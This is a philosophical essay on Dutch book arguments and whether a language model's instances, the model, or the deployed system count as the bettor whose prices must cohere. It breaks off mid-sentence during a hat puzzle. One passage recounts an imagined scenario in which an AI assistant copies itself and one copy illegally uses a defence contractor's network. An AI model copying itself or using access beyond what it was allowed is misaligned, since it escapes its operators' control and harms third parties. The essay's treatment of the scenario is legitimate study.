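Maher, developing a point Isaac Levi made in 1987, objects that a sensible agent would foresee the strategy and refuse the first bet. His example is a drinker who is certain, while sober, that he can't drive safely after ten drinks, but who knows that after ten drinks he would be equally certain that he could. The drinker thinks there is a 50% chance that he will have ten drinks tonight.

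While he is sober, the bookie offers him a bet that costs him 1 if he stays sober. If he gets drunk, the bet pays him 2 if he can't drive safely and costs him 2 if he can. By his present credences the bet is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½, so it looks attractive. If he does get drunk, the bookie offers a second bet that pays him 1 if he can drive safely and costs him 3 if he can't. He accepts because he is by then certain that he can. He loses 1 overall in every case.

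Maher replies that the drinker can work this out in advance. Accepting the first bet means losing 1 for sure, and refusing it means losing nothing, so he refuses. On this view, the second offer is like a tax on the first bet, which makes the real odds worse than they appear. It doesn't help the argument if the drinker is unsure whether the second offer will come, because his loss is then only possible, and it can be rational to risk a loss for a likely gain.

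Skyrms pointed out that Maher wrongly assumes the bookie goes home if the agent refuses the first bets. The bookie planned to come back and buy A if E turned out to be true, and he can do that whether or not the agent took the earlier bets. In the example with 0.80 and 0.60, the agent foresees that after learning E it will sell A for 0.60, though by its present credences A will be worth 0.80 in that case. Refusing today therefore has an expected cost of 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, the same amount that accepting costs for certain.

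Skyrms then breaks the tie by having the bookie add a tiny premium to every trade. An agent who takes the whole package collects more premiums than one who makes only the later sale, so by its own estimate it does better to accept the sure loss. The bookie also has a reason to come back for the later trade. If he started with the same credences as the agent and conditionalizes, he will value A at 0.80 after learning E and will gladly buy it at 0.60.

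The same reply works against the drinker, and rather more strongly. If he refuses the first bet, he avoids a loss only if the bookie stays away. If the bookie finds him drunk, he will take the second bet and, as he now sees it, certainly lose 3. If the probability of this is ½, his expected loss is 1.5, compared with a certain loss of 1 if he takes both bets.

Skyrms agrees with Maher that rationality doesn't require coherence at any cost, and he says the result doesn't oblige anyone to have an updating rule. He shows only that foresight alone doesn't protect an agent with a deviant updating rule from a Dutch book.

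Foresight would help a memoryless instance even less. Nothing in the first session's context indicates that there will be a second session, unless the bookie describes his plan. If he does, the instance might predict that another instance will price A at 0.60 after reading E, but it can't act on that prediction, because the later session will not contain its refusal. Separate sessions almost automatically meet the condition that Skyrms had to argue for, that the later sale goes ahead regardless.

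Whether the first instance should accept its bets then depends on whose losses it counts. If it counts only the bets in its own session, they are fair and it has no reason to refuse them. If it counts a shared account, refusing has the same expected cost as accepting, as it did for Skyrms's agent. Only the operator can escape the loss. Skyrms notes that his agent does not have the option of deciding now never to bet, but an operator could forbid trading in every session at once, or copy the record of earlier trades into later sessions.

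### The reordering test

Skyrms also reports a result that gives a simple way to tell whether timing matters. If an agent conditionalizes, a bookie who trades only before the news can arrange every payoff he could arrange by trading both before and after it. Suppose the agent above will price A at 0.80 after learning E. Buying A from it then has the same payoffs as buying a bet on A today for 0.80 that is called off if E is false. Trades on both dates can therefore be treated as trades at today's prices, which by de Finetti's theorem allow no Dutch book if the agent's credences today are coherent.

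The collapse fails for the agent who will price A at 0.60. Today it would sell the called-off bet for 0.80, and no trade available today has the same payoffs as buying A for 0.60 after E, so the bookie has to wait for the second price.

The test is whether the bookie could have made every trade at once, or in any other order, at the same prices. If he could, the dates of the trades are irrelevant and the book is not diachronic, however long it took to assemble. Otherwise, something changed between the trades, and the next step is to identify what changed.

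The order of the trades doesn't matter in a simultaneous batch. In the first table of trades, one instance priced A at 0.60 and another at 0.45. The bookie could have approached them in either order, because neither session contained anything about the other. Even if he typed one question a few seconds after the other, the difference in timestamps would not make the book diachronic.

Less obviously, sessions a week apart can pass as well. If the weights and context are the same, the network computes the same next-token probabilities in both sessions. Sampling may produce a different answer in the second session, but it could equally have done so in the first. A person never repeats a session this exactly, because they sleep, read the paper and forget things in between.

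The bookie has to check that the context is the same. Some of it may come from the operator, and if that part includes today's date, the context changes from day to day. The bet can also change. "Rain tomorrow" refers to different days when asked on Monday and on Friday, so two prices for it don't make a law-of-one-price book.

The trades usually fail the test when news arrives between the sessions and somebody adds it to the later context. The bookie couldn't have got the later price from a session whose context lacked the news. But he could have got it on Monday from another session by entering the news himself, if he had known it or been willing to make it up. So for a model with fixed weights, the prices differ because the text in the context differs, and time matters only because some text isn't available until later.

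A memory feature makes the order matter in another way. Suppose one session quotes 0.60 for A, and the feature saves that figure and adds it to the context of the next session. The second instance may repeat it. If the bookie had visited the sessions in the opposite order, the feature might have saved 0.45 instead. The first trade therefore influences the second price, which never happens when the sessions are isolated. The pair is then more like one person at two different times, because the later session keeps some of what the earlier one contained. How much it keeps depends on what the feature saves, so the bookie should read the saved notes before deciding that the second instance "learned E and nothing more".

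An update to the model changes its weights. If the operator keeps the old version available, the bookie can trade with both versions on the same afternoon, and the book passes the test. If the operator has withdrawn the old version, the bookie can no longer trade with it, so the trades can't be reordered. Even then, the update may not count as learning. Maher proposes that regarding a change of opinion as learning is the same thing as obeying Reflection towards it. Retraining might add a fact about A, or it might alter the model's tone and shift its price for A as a side effect. The old version would have had reason to defer only to the first kind of change.

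### The same book at a single moment

If the prices differ because of the text in the context, a bookie should be able to run Lewis's book without waiting. He opens two sessions with the same background text and adds one sentence to the second saying that E is true. Instance 1, without the sentence, has the earlier prices. Instance 2, with the sentence, prices A at 0.60. The bookie sells the called-off bet and the side bet to instance 1 and buys A from instance 2 at the same moment.

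In the original strategy he bought A only if E was true. Now he buys it straight away, so the table needs separate columns for the outcomes in which the added sentence is false.

| Instance | Bet | Price | Bookie's side | E and A | E, not A | A, not E | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if A, called off if not E | 0.80 | sells | −0.20 | +0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 if E | 0.10 | sells | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
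| 2 | 1 if A | 0.60 | buys | +0.40 | −0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Total | | | | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

The bookie makes 0.10 for certain if E is true. If E is false, he has an ordinary gamble on A and could lose 0.50. He can fix this by making his purchase from instance 2 a called-off bet too, refunded if E is false. An instance that is certain of E will assign no value to the extra clause and keep its price at 0.60. The last two entries in that row then become zero, and the bookie makes 0.10 in every column.

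With that change, the diachronic book becomes very like the law-of-one-price book between two sessions. The bookie sells a called-off bet at 0.80, buys the same bet at 0.60, and uses the side bet to spread the gain. The book doesn't require time to pass or a single agent to have held both prices.

The bookie should compare the called-off prices, not the plain ones, because with plain prices the pair can lose more when instance 2 responds correctly to the news. Suppose instance 1 has a credence of 0.1 in A if E is false. Its plain price for A is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. If instance 2 conditionalizes perfectly and prices A at 0.80, the bookie can buy A from instance 1 at 0.45 and sell it to instance 2 at 0.80, for a certain profit of 0.35. If instance 2 gives the faulty price of 0.60, the same trade earns him only 0.15.

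This is the prescient bookie's trick from the cricket example, but here the bookie doesn't need to foresee anything. Mahtani's rule that he may see credences only in real time protects a single person who changes her mind, because her two prices never exist at the same time. The rule doesn't protect two instances running side by side, because he can see both their prices at once. If we counted a gap in plain prices between an informed and an uninformed instance as a fault, we would again be forbidding agents to learn anything.

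### Being told E and being asked to suppose E

A bookie can also get a price for A from instance 1 by asking it to suppose that E is true, which is different from telling it that E is true. Easwaran and Stern treat supposition as something a person can adopt temporarily, for a particular purpose, while keeping their existing beliefs. A price under a supposition is a price for the called-off bet, and it should equal the price of "A and E" divided by the price of E, which is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

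If instance 1 answers 0.60 when asked to suppose E, while still pricing "A and E" at 0.40 and E at 0.50, its three prices are inconsistent. The bookie can buy the called-off bet at 0.60, sell the assembled version at 0.80, add the side bet and make his 0.10 from one session. This is a synchronic book because it doesn't involve updating. The same 0.60 can therefore be evidence of two different faults, depending on the question asked, so the record of trades should include the exact wording. A phrase like "given that E" could be read either way. Stating whether the bet is refunded if E is false removes most of the ambiguity.

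There may also be no fault. An instance that reads "E is true" has learned that somebody wrote this, and it may doubt them. If it gives the sentence a probability of 5/7 of being true, its price for A should be 0.8 × 5/7 + 0.1 × 2/7 = 0.60, the same price that looked like a violation of conditionalization. The bookie can distinguish the two possibilities with the called-off bet, which is refunded if E is false. A doubtful instance should raise its price to 0.80, because the refund removes the risk of losing money if E is false. An instance that keeps its price at 0.60 disagrees with instance 1 about how strongly E supports A. The bookie can also ask instance 2 for its price on E. If that is well short of 1, the instance hasn't learned E in the sense that Lewis's argument requires.

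Messages can fail to arrive, too. Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the theorems behind these books assume the different things an agent might learn exclude one another, so an agent that might learn E can't also be one that might learn something else compatible with E. Real sessions often break this condition, since E can be true without anyone mentioning it. Suppose the bookie has sold the two early bets to an agent that only sometimes hears about E. If E and A are both true and the agent hears nothing, its price for A doesn't fall to 0.60, and the bookie can't count on buying A at that price. With only the early bets, he loses 0.30. He would have to write his bets on whether the message arrives rather than on whether E is true.

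Finally, the bookie might tell instance 2 that E is true when he knows it is false. If instance 2 believes him, he can sell it a bet on E for close to 1 and keep the money. Like the profit from Betty's coin, this comes from his knowing something the instance doesn't, and the prices in that session may be coherent. He can turn the lie into a Dutch book by buying the same bet from instance 1 at 0.50. If instance 2 pays the full 1, he makes 0.50 whether E is true or false. But the two prices differ only because he lied, and he could create the same difference between any two instances that believe what they read.

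## Deciding which prices have to agree

Christensen used the married couple who disagree about rain to criticise the diachronic Dutch book. Because the couple hold their two prices at the same moment, they resemble two instances of a model even more closely than they resemble one person at two different times.

### The couple with one bank account

In what Christensen calls a Double Agent Dutch Book, two spouses have a joint bank account. One has a credence of 25% in rain tomorrow and the other has a credence of 50%. Let the husband be the one at 25%. He thinks a dry day is three times as likely as a wet one, so he considers it fair to lose 3 if it rains and win 1 if it doesn't. His wife thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so she considers it fair to win 2 if it rains and lose 2 if it doesn't. The table shows the couple's gains.

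| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Husband's bet | −3 | +1 |
| Wife's bet | +2 | −2 |
| Joint account | −1 | −1 |

Each spouse expects to break even on their own bet, but together the bets lose the account £1 whether or not it rains. The bookie has in effect bought a £4 bet on rain from the husband at 0.25 and sold the same bet to the wife at 0.50. This is a law-of-one-price book, and it differs from the book against two instances at 0.60 and 0.45 only in its numbers.

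Christensen concludes that the Dutch book against a husband and wife shows that their credences in rain disagree, which was obvious from the start, but not that they ought to agree. We would need some other reason to think that they should.

He then applies to the couple a version of the Dutch strategy used against people who violate Reflection, the principle of deferring to one's own later credences. This Double Agent Dutch Strategy would support a mock principle he calls *Solidarity*, which requires a husband's credence in rain, given that his wife's credence is r, to be r.

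For example, suppose the husband thinks there is a 0.5 chance that his wife's credence in rain is 0.50, and that learning it is 0.50 would leave his own credence at 0.25. The bookie doesn't know her credence either. He makes two trades with the husband, asks the wife for her price, and trades with her only if it is 0.50. The table shows the bookie's gains.

| Bettor | Bet | Price | Bookie's side | Wife at 0.50, rain | Wife at 0.50, no rain | Wife at another price |
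|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 0.25 if wife is at 0.50 | 0.125 | sells | −0.125 | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| Husband | 1 if rain, called off unless wife is at 0.50 | 0.25 | buys | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Wife | 1 if rain | 0.50 | sells | −0.50 | +0.50 | no bet |
| Total | | | | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 |

If a sure loss were enough to establish Reflection, this sure loss would establish Solidarity, and it would be irrational to disagree with one's spouse after learning what they think, which is absurd. So anyone who takes a sure loss to show irrationality in one person's bets at two times has to explain why it doesn't show irrationality in two people's bets at one time.

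Anyone who describes the two-instance book as a synchronic book against one agent also has to explain how two instances differ from a husband and wife.

### One purse and one aim

One could reply that the couple do have something to fix, because they share their money, both want more of it, and have together made bets that are certain to lose some. If they were strangers with separate accounts, each would have taken a bet they liked, and one of them would have won.

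Hedden compares diachronic Dutch books to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. The comparison also fits the couple. Suppose the bookie adds a premium of 0.01 to each bet, making it slightly better than fair. The table gives each spouse's estimate of the expected change in the joint account.

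| | Husband's estimate | Wife's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both bet | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Only the husband bets | +0.01 | −0.99 |
| Only the wife bets | −0.99 | +0.01 |
| Neither bets | 0 | 0 |

The husband expects his wife's bet to lose money because he thinks she is paying twice the right price for a bet on rain, while she thinks he is selling bets on rain at half the right price. Each expects their own bet to add 0.01 to the account, whatever the other does, but if both bet, they are certain to lose 0.98.

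In the usual story, the prisoners don't care about each other, whereas spouses do. Hedden considers the same difference between the prisoners and a person's earlier and later selves, and thinks it doesn't matter. The selves can be exploited because they disagree about how to promote interests they share. The same is true of the spouses, and of two instances trading in good faith for one operator.

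To avoid being exploited, the couple could let only one of them bet, consult each other before either bets, or agree on a common price for outsiders, such as 0.40. The husband would then think they overpaid by 0.15 when buying at that price, and the wife would think they undercharged by 0.10 when selling at it, but no bookie could exploit the difference between their opinions.

All these remedies change how the couple trade but leave their credences at 25% and 50%. A shared purse therefore gives people a practical reason to coordinate their bets. Showing that either partner's belief about rain was irrational would require a different kind of reason.

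In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen discusses a case of Maher's in which the reward for changing a belief is much larger. A superior being offers someone eternal bliss if he comes to believe that pigs can fly, which he could do by taking a drug. He might have an excellent practical reason to take it, but beforehand he would not regard the resulting belief as reasonable or want to bet on flying pigs. If eternal bliss can't make a belief reasonable, saving £1 on a weather bet can't either.

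Disagreement can also be a reason to change one's mind because other people's opinions are evidence. Hedden finds it plausible that jurors who learn that they disagree should move towards a common opinion for this reason. The spouses might do the same once they learn each other's opinions. But a sensible colleague's opinion about the weather would be equally good evidence, even if she had her own bank account. An instance that never receives the other instance's price doesn't have this reason to change its own.

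### One person at two times

The couple would be less of a problem for the diachronic argument if one person's beliefs over time had to fit together in a way that two people's beliefs don't. Hedden denies that they must, but he begins with two cases that seem to count against him. Fickle Frank is a physicist who favours one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning, a third at lunch and a fourth by tea, without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but the physicists at a conference in Frankfurt don't, even though they support at least a dozen interpretations between them.

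Hedden thinks the difference between Frank and the physicists lies in their evidence, although the natural explanation is that Frank is one person and the physicists are many. Frank's evidence stays the same all day, while the physicists presumably have different evidence from one another. If the physicists all had the same evidence, they would have to agree too.

Hedden's position, *time-slice rationality*, consists of two claims. The first is that what someone ought to believe at a time doesn't depend directly on what they believe at other times. The second is that their beliefs about their own past or future opinions play the same role in their reasoning as their beliefs about other people's opinions. Sarah Moss has also defended an approach centred on time-slices. On this view, the diachronic Dutch book argument begs the question, because it assumes that one person at different times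 must avoid a joint loss that separate people may rationally incur.

One of Hedden's arguments uses a case much like running two instances of a model. A teletransporter in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and builds two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Lefty, Righty, both or neither is the original woman. But if Lefty then learns something new, we can work out what Lefty should believe from Lefty's evidence without settling that dispute.

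An operator does something similar by copying a conversation into two sessions. Both instances have the same weights and start with the same text, but each then receives its own messages. If one reads a forecast of rain, it should raise its price, but the other has no reason to. We don't have to know which of them, if either, is "really" the original instance.

The case leaves some questions about simultaneous instances open, however, because Hedden's claims concern how one time-slice relates to another. Someone who thinks that a model is a single mind could say that all its current sessions belong to the same time-slice. The sessions' prices would then have to agree by the ordinary standard that Alan's credences about whales failed to meet.

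Hedden focuses on time-slices because he holds that what someone ought to believe depends on their perspective on the world, which consists of their present mental state. On this view, two sessions with different texts look like two perspectives. To count them as one, we would have to find a mental state that includes both, but neither session's computation receives anything from the other.

Hedden also accepts *Uniqueness*, the principle that a given body of total evidence makes exactly one set of attitudes rational. This principle applies even if the instances are separate agents. On this view, if two instances with the same total evidence price A at 0.60 and 0.45, at least one of them is less than ideally rational. The same would be true of two people, and it would be true even if no bookie existed. The prices ought to agree because of Uniqueness, and the Dutch book only draws attention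 to the gap between them.

This principle applies unusually well to model instances, because two instances of one model with identical contexts have the same total evidence. Two jurors who sit through the same trial rarely do, because they differ in their memories and background knowledge.

Many philosophers reject Uniqueness, though. They think people with the same evidence may rationally differ, perhaps because one gives more weight to simplicity and another to explanatory power. Hedden replies that when the evidence leaves several weightings open, a rational person should adopt the whole range of credences instead of picking one. If the evidence on A supported every credence from 0.45 to 0.60, both instances would have gone beyond it by naming a single number. Someone who thinks each instance may pick a number from the range can fault the pair only by treating them as one agent.

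Abelard Podgorski objects to time-slice rationality in *A Reply to the Synchronist*. He argues that norms over time can withstand Hedden's objections if they govern processes, which take time. This seems right about at least some reasoning, and such norms could apply across the steps of one long answer from a model. But two sessions that exchange no information are not stages of one reasoning process, so Podgorski's norms would not require their prices to agree.

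### The instance as the bettor

The strongest support for treating each instance as a separate agent comes from the way earlier answers in a conversation constrain later ones. Goldstein considers a model that has said, in one conversation, that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, where A and B can't both be true. It is then asked how likely it is that one or the other is true. Both earlier answers are in the context, so a powerful model that was certain of the laws of probability would have to answer 70%. In a new session, those answers are missing, and the model could give a different figure.

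This is why he thinks *the agent of the context* may escape the incoherence he finds in *the agent of the model*. One model could produce many context agents, each with opinions that depend on how it happened to answer its first few questions. When one context replaces another, the earlier agent is gone. Its successor runs on the same weights but lacks the earlier outputs and may have quite different preferences.

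If the same is true of contexts that run side by side, the instance that prices A at 0.60 and the instance that prices it at 0.45 are two agents, and the bookie has made an interpersonal book, as he did with the couple.

This candidate lets an operator make any model "coherent" by opening a new session for every question, because an instance that answers one question about one bet can't contradict itself. That can seem far too lenient, but an isolated instance has only its own context. Alan has both credences available at once and could compare them, so we wouldn't accept the excuse that one Alan priced the first bet on whales and a different Alan priced the second. We can still criticize the model, since one that gives erratic answers to the same question is unreliable even if none of its instances is incoherent.

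Goldstein himself questions whether coherence within a context is enough for rational belief. He imagines a human whose betting dispositions conflict, but who bets coherently whenever they remember their previous bets. This person resembles what philosophers call a *resolute* chooser. Such a chooser might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. After picking A over B and B over C, they stick with A over C, even though they prefer C. It is unclear whether the chooser has coherent preferences that their early choices created, or incoherent preferences that their early choices stop them from acting on.

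It is also unclear whether an instance that outputs 0.60 for A and repeats it for an hour has a credence in A or is only matching its first answer.

The boundary of an instance is not perfectly clear either. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* that a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world, so the hardware evidently isn't what unites it. A better candidate is that each new answer is computed from the text of the earlier ones. By that standard, two instances that constantly exchange full transcripts would begin to count as one agent too. So how separate two sessions are depends on how much of one's text reaches the other, and isolated sessions are the clearest case of separate agents.

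### The model as the bettor

The case for treating the model as a single believer begins with the fact that people keep their beliefs between conversations. Someone who is asleep, or busy with something else, still believes that Paris is in France. A model's weights seem to store beliefs in a similar way. Whatever the model learned about Paris in training is available in every session, so it would be odd to say that a million instances independently formed a million beliefs about where Paris is.

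On this view, sessions are like separate conversations with one person. If the model prices A at 0.60 in one session and 0.45 in another, it has two prices for the same bet at the same time. The bookie's trades are then a synchronic Dutch book, and the model has what Armendt calls "divided-mind" inconsistency.

Researchers have looked for such beliefs inside models. Thomas Hofweber and colleagues, whose proposal Goldstein discusses, estimate a model's degree of belief in A by asking it whether A is true. They add up the probabilities the model gives to every way of saying yes, then divide by the total for every way of saying yes or no. Other researchers train a classifier to estimate whether a sentence is true, using a network's internal state as it processes the sentence. The classifier's estimate can differ from what the model writes, which suggests that a model may represent a claim as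 false and still assert it.

Goldstein doubts that these internal states are beliefs. A person's beliefs combine with their desires to make some actions more attractive than others, whereas the system selects a model's next token according to its probability. He allows that a network could in principle contain hidden beliefs and desires that together control those probabilities. But he argues that the bets such a system accepted would still lack the coherence we expect of rational action.

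Suppose researchers found one stable internal credence of 0.52 behind the prices of 0.60 and 0.45. There would then be a good case for a single believer, but its belief would be coherent and the two prices would be poor reports of it. The bookie would have exposed a fault in how the model states its opinions. If researchers instead found a different value in each session, they would have evidence against a single opinion about A. Either result is possible, because a network's internal state depends on its input text as well as its weights.

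Someone could give up the claim that the model has a single opinion and say instead that its weights contain a rule for turning text into prices. The whole rule exists at one time, even though different sessions apply it to different texts. In defending the diachronic argument, Skyrms and Armendt both place the inconsistency at the initial time, between an agent's credences and the updating rule it already has. Someone defending the unity of a model could likewise place the inconsistency in its weights, before any session begins.

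*Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* contains a good reply to this. Christensen imagines that learning a friend was trying to quit smoking would, for emotional reasons, make him confident that the friend would succeed. Yet he isn't now inclined to bet at long odds that a friend who tries to quit will succeed. He is disposed to form the belief, but he doesn't endorse that disposition. In his view, a rule commits someone to bets now only if they regard the credence it would produce as the reasonable one to have on that evidence.

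A model's weights give it dispositions. A stray remark about coffee may shift its price for a stock, but that doesn't mean anything in the model endorses a link between coffee and share prices. One could test this by showing both contexts to one instance and asking what price would be reasonable in each. If it says the coffee should make no difference, the two prices resemble Christensen's reaction to his friend. If it defends 0.60 with the coffee and 0.45 without it, that instance does endorse a link, and we can criticise that view without deciding whether the model as a whole is an agent.

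Another argument for the single believer comes from *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they are the best explanation of its behaviour. Goldstein describes an organism that does what best serves its goals 95% of the time and acts at random the other 5%. The best explanation of its behaviour is still one set of beliefs and desires, plus some noise. If a model priced A close to 0.52 in almost every session, we might likewise explain the occasional 0.60 or 0.45 as noise around a single belief.

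Goldstein thinks that the "beliefs plus noise" explanation fails for language models because we have a better one. The token probabilities predict what the model will write, including the answers that "beliefs plus noise" would leave unexplained. This argument is not decisive, because a complete account of someone's neurons would also predict their behaviour in more detail than their beliefs do, and few people would conclude that they had no beliefs. He also suggests that behaving as coherently as humans do might be enough to count as a believer in the ordinary sense. Whether a model is one believer may therefore depend partly on how consistent its prices are across sessions.

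In some cases, a single believer looks much less plausible. Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest, as Goldstein reports, that a model has no fixed psychology but plays different characters in different contexts. An operator can run a cautious insurance adviser and a reckless gambler on the same weights at the same time. If they price a flood differently, the conflict is between two characters, and we would not normally attribute both opinions to whatever plays them. Joshua Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has compared a model to a book. When two characters in a novel contradict each other, we don't attribute contradictory beliefs to the novel.

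The comparison with a book works best for opinions that depend on the role or the surrounding text. It is less convincing for the location of Paris, since nearly every character a model plays will put it in France. A reasonable compromise would attribute to the model the beliefs that stay the same across a wide range of contexts, and attribute the rest to its instances. But the two prices for A differ, which on this compromise is evidence against their belonging to the model. Stronger evidence that the prices depend on context would therefore weaken the bookie's case that they express one belief.

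### The deployed system as the bettor

A third candidate is the deployed system, which consists of the instances, the software that connects them, and the people or company operating them. This choice is natural for anyone who thinks first about accounts and contracts, because a customer who accepts two offers from one company's trading service will expect the company to honour both.

Arbel and colleagues describe how hard it may become to identify the parties. In their imagined 2030 scenario, a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, and the copies work with models from other companies. Months later, it emerges that one of the AIs involved broke the law by using a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies might be one agent, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

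The paper separates two problems that such a case raises. *Thin* identity connects each AI action to a human who is answerable for it. *Thick* identity divides AIs into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that penalties reach the units whose behaviour they are supposed to change. Weights don't determine thick identity, because copies of one model may have competing goals and different models may share a goal.

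Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and make contracts in its own name, and a digital certificate would mark each of its official actions. If two instances traded under the same certificate, the law would treat both trades as the A-corp's. A bookie would then have two prices from one legal party at the same time, and could present his trades as a synchronic Dutch book against it.

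Unlike an isolated instance, the deployed system can also keep a list of all current prices, route every question about A to one instance, or check for conflicts before accepting a trade. It is reasonable to criticise a bettor for conflicting prices when it could have compared them, and here only the system could. The system has the same practical reason to coordinate as the couple, and it can act on that reason.

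But the couple also show why it's hard to accuse this candidate of irrational belief. Joint ownership didn't turn the husband's and wife's credences into one set of beliefs, and a certificate wouldn't either. Similarly, if two dealers at one bank quote different prices for the same bond, the bank has a bad pricing procedure and will lose money, but it doesn't follow that the bank has contradictory beliefs about the bond or that either dealer is mistaken about it.

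Shared goals don't prevent a Dutch book, for the reason Hedden gave. Arbel and colleagues expect that AIs controlling an A-corp will want to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. If this works as they hope, the AIs in each A-corp will agree about what they want. But they could still disagree about whether it will rain, and that disagreement is enough for a bookie to make a Dutch book against them as a group.

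If the operator has adopted an official forecast that the instances are supposed to report, the system has something that works like a belief, and an instance that departs from the forecast has misreported the system's price. A Dutch book is then evidence of faulty reports more than of a contradiction in the forecast, as it is when a model has a stored credence behind its prices. Who pays for the loss is a separate practical question, which contracts and law would settle.

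### Simultaneous prices and synchronic books

The three candidates can be hard to tell apart when one company runs one model in two sessions, but they are easier to distinguish if the sessions involve different operators or different models. In each row of the table, both prices for A are available at the same time.

| Source of the two prices | Instance as bettor | Model as bettor | Deployed system as bettor |
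|---|---|---|---|
| One answer in one session | synchronic | synchronic | synchronic |
| Two sessions, same model, same operator | interpersonal | synchronic | synchronic |
| Two sessions, same model, different operators | interpersonal | synchronic | interpersonal |
| Two sessions, different models, same operator | interpersonal | interpersonal | synchronic |

The bookie's trades and profit can be identical in all four rows. If shared weights make the second row synchronic, then the third is synchronic too, although it involves two rival companies that licensed the same model. If the shared account is the reason instead, then the fourth row also counts as synchronic, although its two networks may have nothing in common.

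The table also shows that simultaneous prices are necessary but not sufficient for a synchronic book. The trades themselves can be hours apart if they pass the reordering test. The husband and wife have their credences at exactly the same moment, but the book against them is still interpersonal.

The instance seems the best default unit for judging whether beliefs are irrational. It is the smallest unit that has a whole context available when it answers, and two conflicting prices in one context are hard to excuse. Accusing the model of irrational belief requires evidence that the two prices express one opinion, and shared weights alone don't provide it. The deployed system is the better unit for a complaint about careless trading, because its operator can compare the prices and change the procedure.

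The default can change as operators connect their instances. Suppose an operator adds a shared record where each instance reads the others' prices and writes its own before trading. The second instance now has the first one's 0.60 in its context when it answers 0.45. It may have a good reason to disagree, as a wife may after hearing her husband's view. But if it has accepted 0.60 as the group's price and also quotes 0.45 on the group's behalf, both prices are in one context, and the bookie can make a synchronic book against that instance alone.

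## Checking what each instance was told and what the bookie knew

Instances that don't share a record may quote different prices just because they have read different things. Suppose two instances start with the same background text and a credence of 0.5 that a shipment will arrive late. Instance 1 then reads a weather report that is twice as likely if the shipment will be late as if it won't, which raises its credence to 2/3. Instance 2 instead reads a port message that is three times as likely if the shipment will be late, which raises its credence to 3/4.

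Both instances have conditionalized correctly, but a bookie can still buy a £1 bet on lateness from instance 1 for about 67p, sell it to instance 2 for 75p, and keep about 8p whatever happens. As with the told and untold instances, the gap between their prices isn't a fault, though here each instance has evidence the other lacks.

If the two documents are independent of each other once we know whether the shipment is late, someone who read both would multiply the two factors and get odds of six to one, which is a credence of 6/7, or about 0.86. Both prices, and therefore their average, are too low given the combined evidence, but each price is correct for what its instance had read.

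### What the bookie may know

In the classic argument, the bookie may not know anything relevant that the bettor doesn't, because a better-informed bookie can win money from anyone, however coherent. The bookie has only the list of credences, as in Mahtani's spreadsheet. *Four Brides for Twelve Brothers* (Bovens 2006) includes this limit in a fable about a mother who pays for her daughters' weddings by betting against their suitors. She can't keep a secret, so she can never profit from private information.

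Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) note in *Bets on Hats* that a bookie who exploits a person's credences knows no more than she does only if she knows those credences herself, and that writers usually assume she does. For a bookie to know no more than the members of a group, every member has to know whatever the bookie knows about the members' credences.

Isolated instances do not meet this condition. The bookie in the shipment case knows both prices, while each instance knows only its own. If instance 1 learned that an equally sensible instance with the same starting point had reached 0.75, it would have reason to raise its own price, and the gap might close before the bookie could trade.

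A bookie who has read both documents and has a credence of 6/7 can buy a bet from each instance and expect to make about 30p in total, compared with the 8p he could make for certain. This isn't a Dutch book, because he loses both bets if the shipment arrives on time.

Bettors can also learn from the offer of a bet. Ramsey remarked that proposing a bet may change a person's opinion, and Bovens and Rabinowicz give the example of someone who becomes less confident because he suspects that the other side has special expertise. An instance might therefore give one price when asked a neutral question and another when someone says he wants to trade.

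### The hats puzzle

It would be more worrying if a bookie with no extra knowledge could exploit a group whose members reasoned perfectly, trusted one another and wanted the same thing. Rabinowicz suggested such a case to Bovens in 2001, adapting Todd Ebert's mathematical puzzle about hats. Bovens's fable presented the case as a working Dutch book, but he and Rabinowicz later concluded that the Dutch book fails.

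Three players each put on a hat in the dark. A separate fair coin toss decided whether each hat is black or white. Let A be the claim that the hats are not all the same colour. A is true in six of the eight equally likely combinations, so everyone has a credence of 3/4 in A.

Then the lights go on, and each player sees the other two hats but not her own. If A is true, two of the players see one hat of each colour and become certain of A, while the third sees two matching hats. If A is false, all three see matching hats. So at least one player always sees matching hats. Any player who does knows that A depends on the colour of her own hat, so her credence in A falls to 1/2.

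The bookie sells the group a bet on A while the lights are off and offers to buy one back when they are on. The players draw on a common fund. The table shows the bookie's gains if both trades take place.

| When | Bet | Price | Bookie's side | Hats differ | Hats all match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights off | 4 if A | 3 | sells | −1 | +3 |
| Lights on | 4 if A | 2 | buys | +2 | −2 |
| Total | | | | +1 | +1 |

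The bookie doesn't need to see the hats. Everyone knows the whole arrangement in advance, including his two offers, and knows that the others know it. The players also have the same starting credences and no reason to distrust one another, unlike Christensen's husband and wife. They don't need to disagree either, because if the hats all match, all three have a credence of 1/2.

The two trades don't have to happen at different times either. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe a version with a fourth player, Diana, who has no hat and can't see anyone else's. Her credence in A is 3/4 while at least one of the others has a credence of 1/2, so the bookie can try to make both trades at once. This version more closely matches instances running side by side.

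### Why the bookie can't count on a seller

The bookie buys only one bet when the lights are on, so if several players volunteer to sell, he picks one at random. Suppose every player who sees matching hats volunteers, and Alice is one of them. If the hats differ, she is the only volunteer and he is certain to pick her. If they all match, there are three volunteers and she has a 1/3 chance. Her credence in A, given that he picks her, should therefore be

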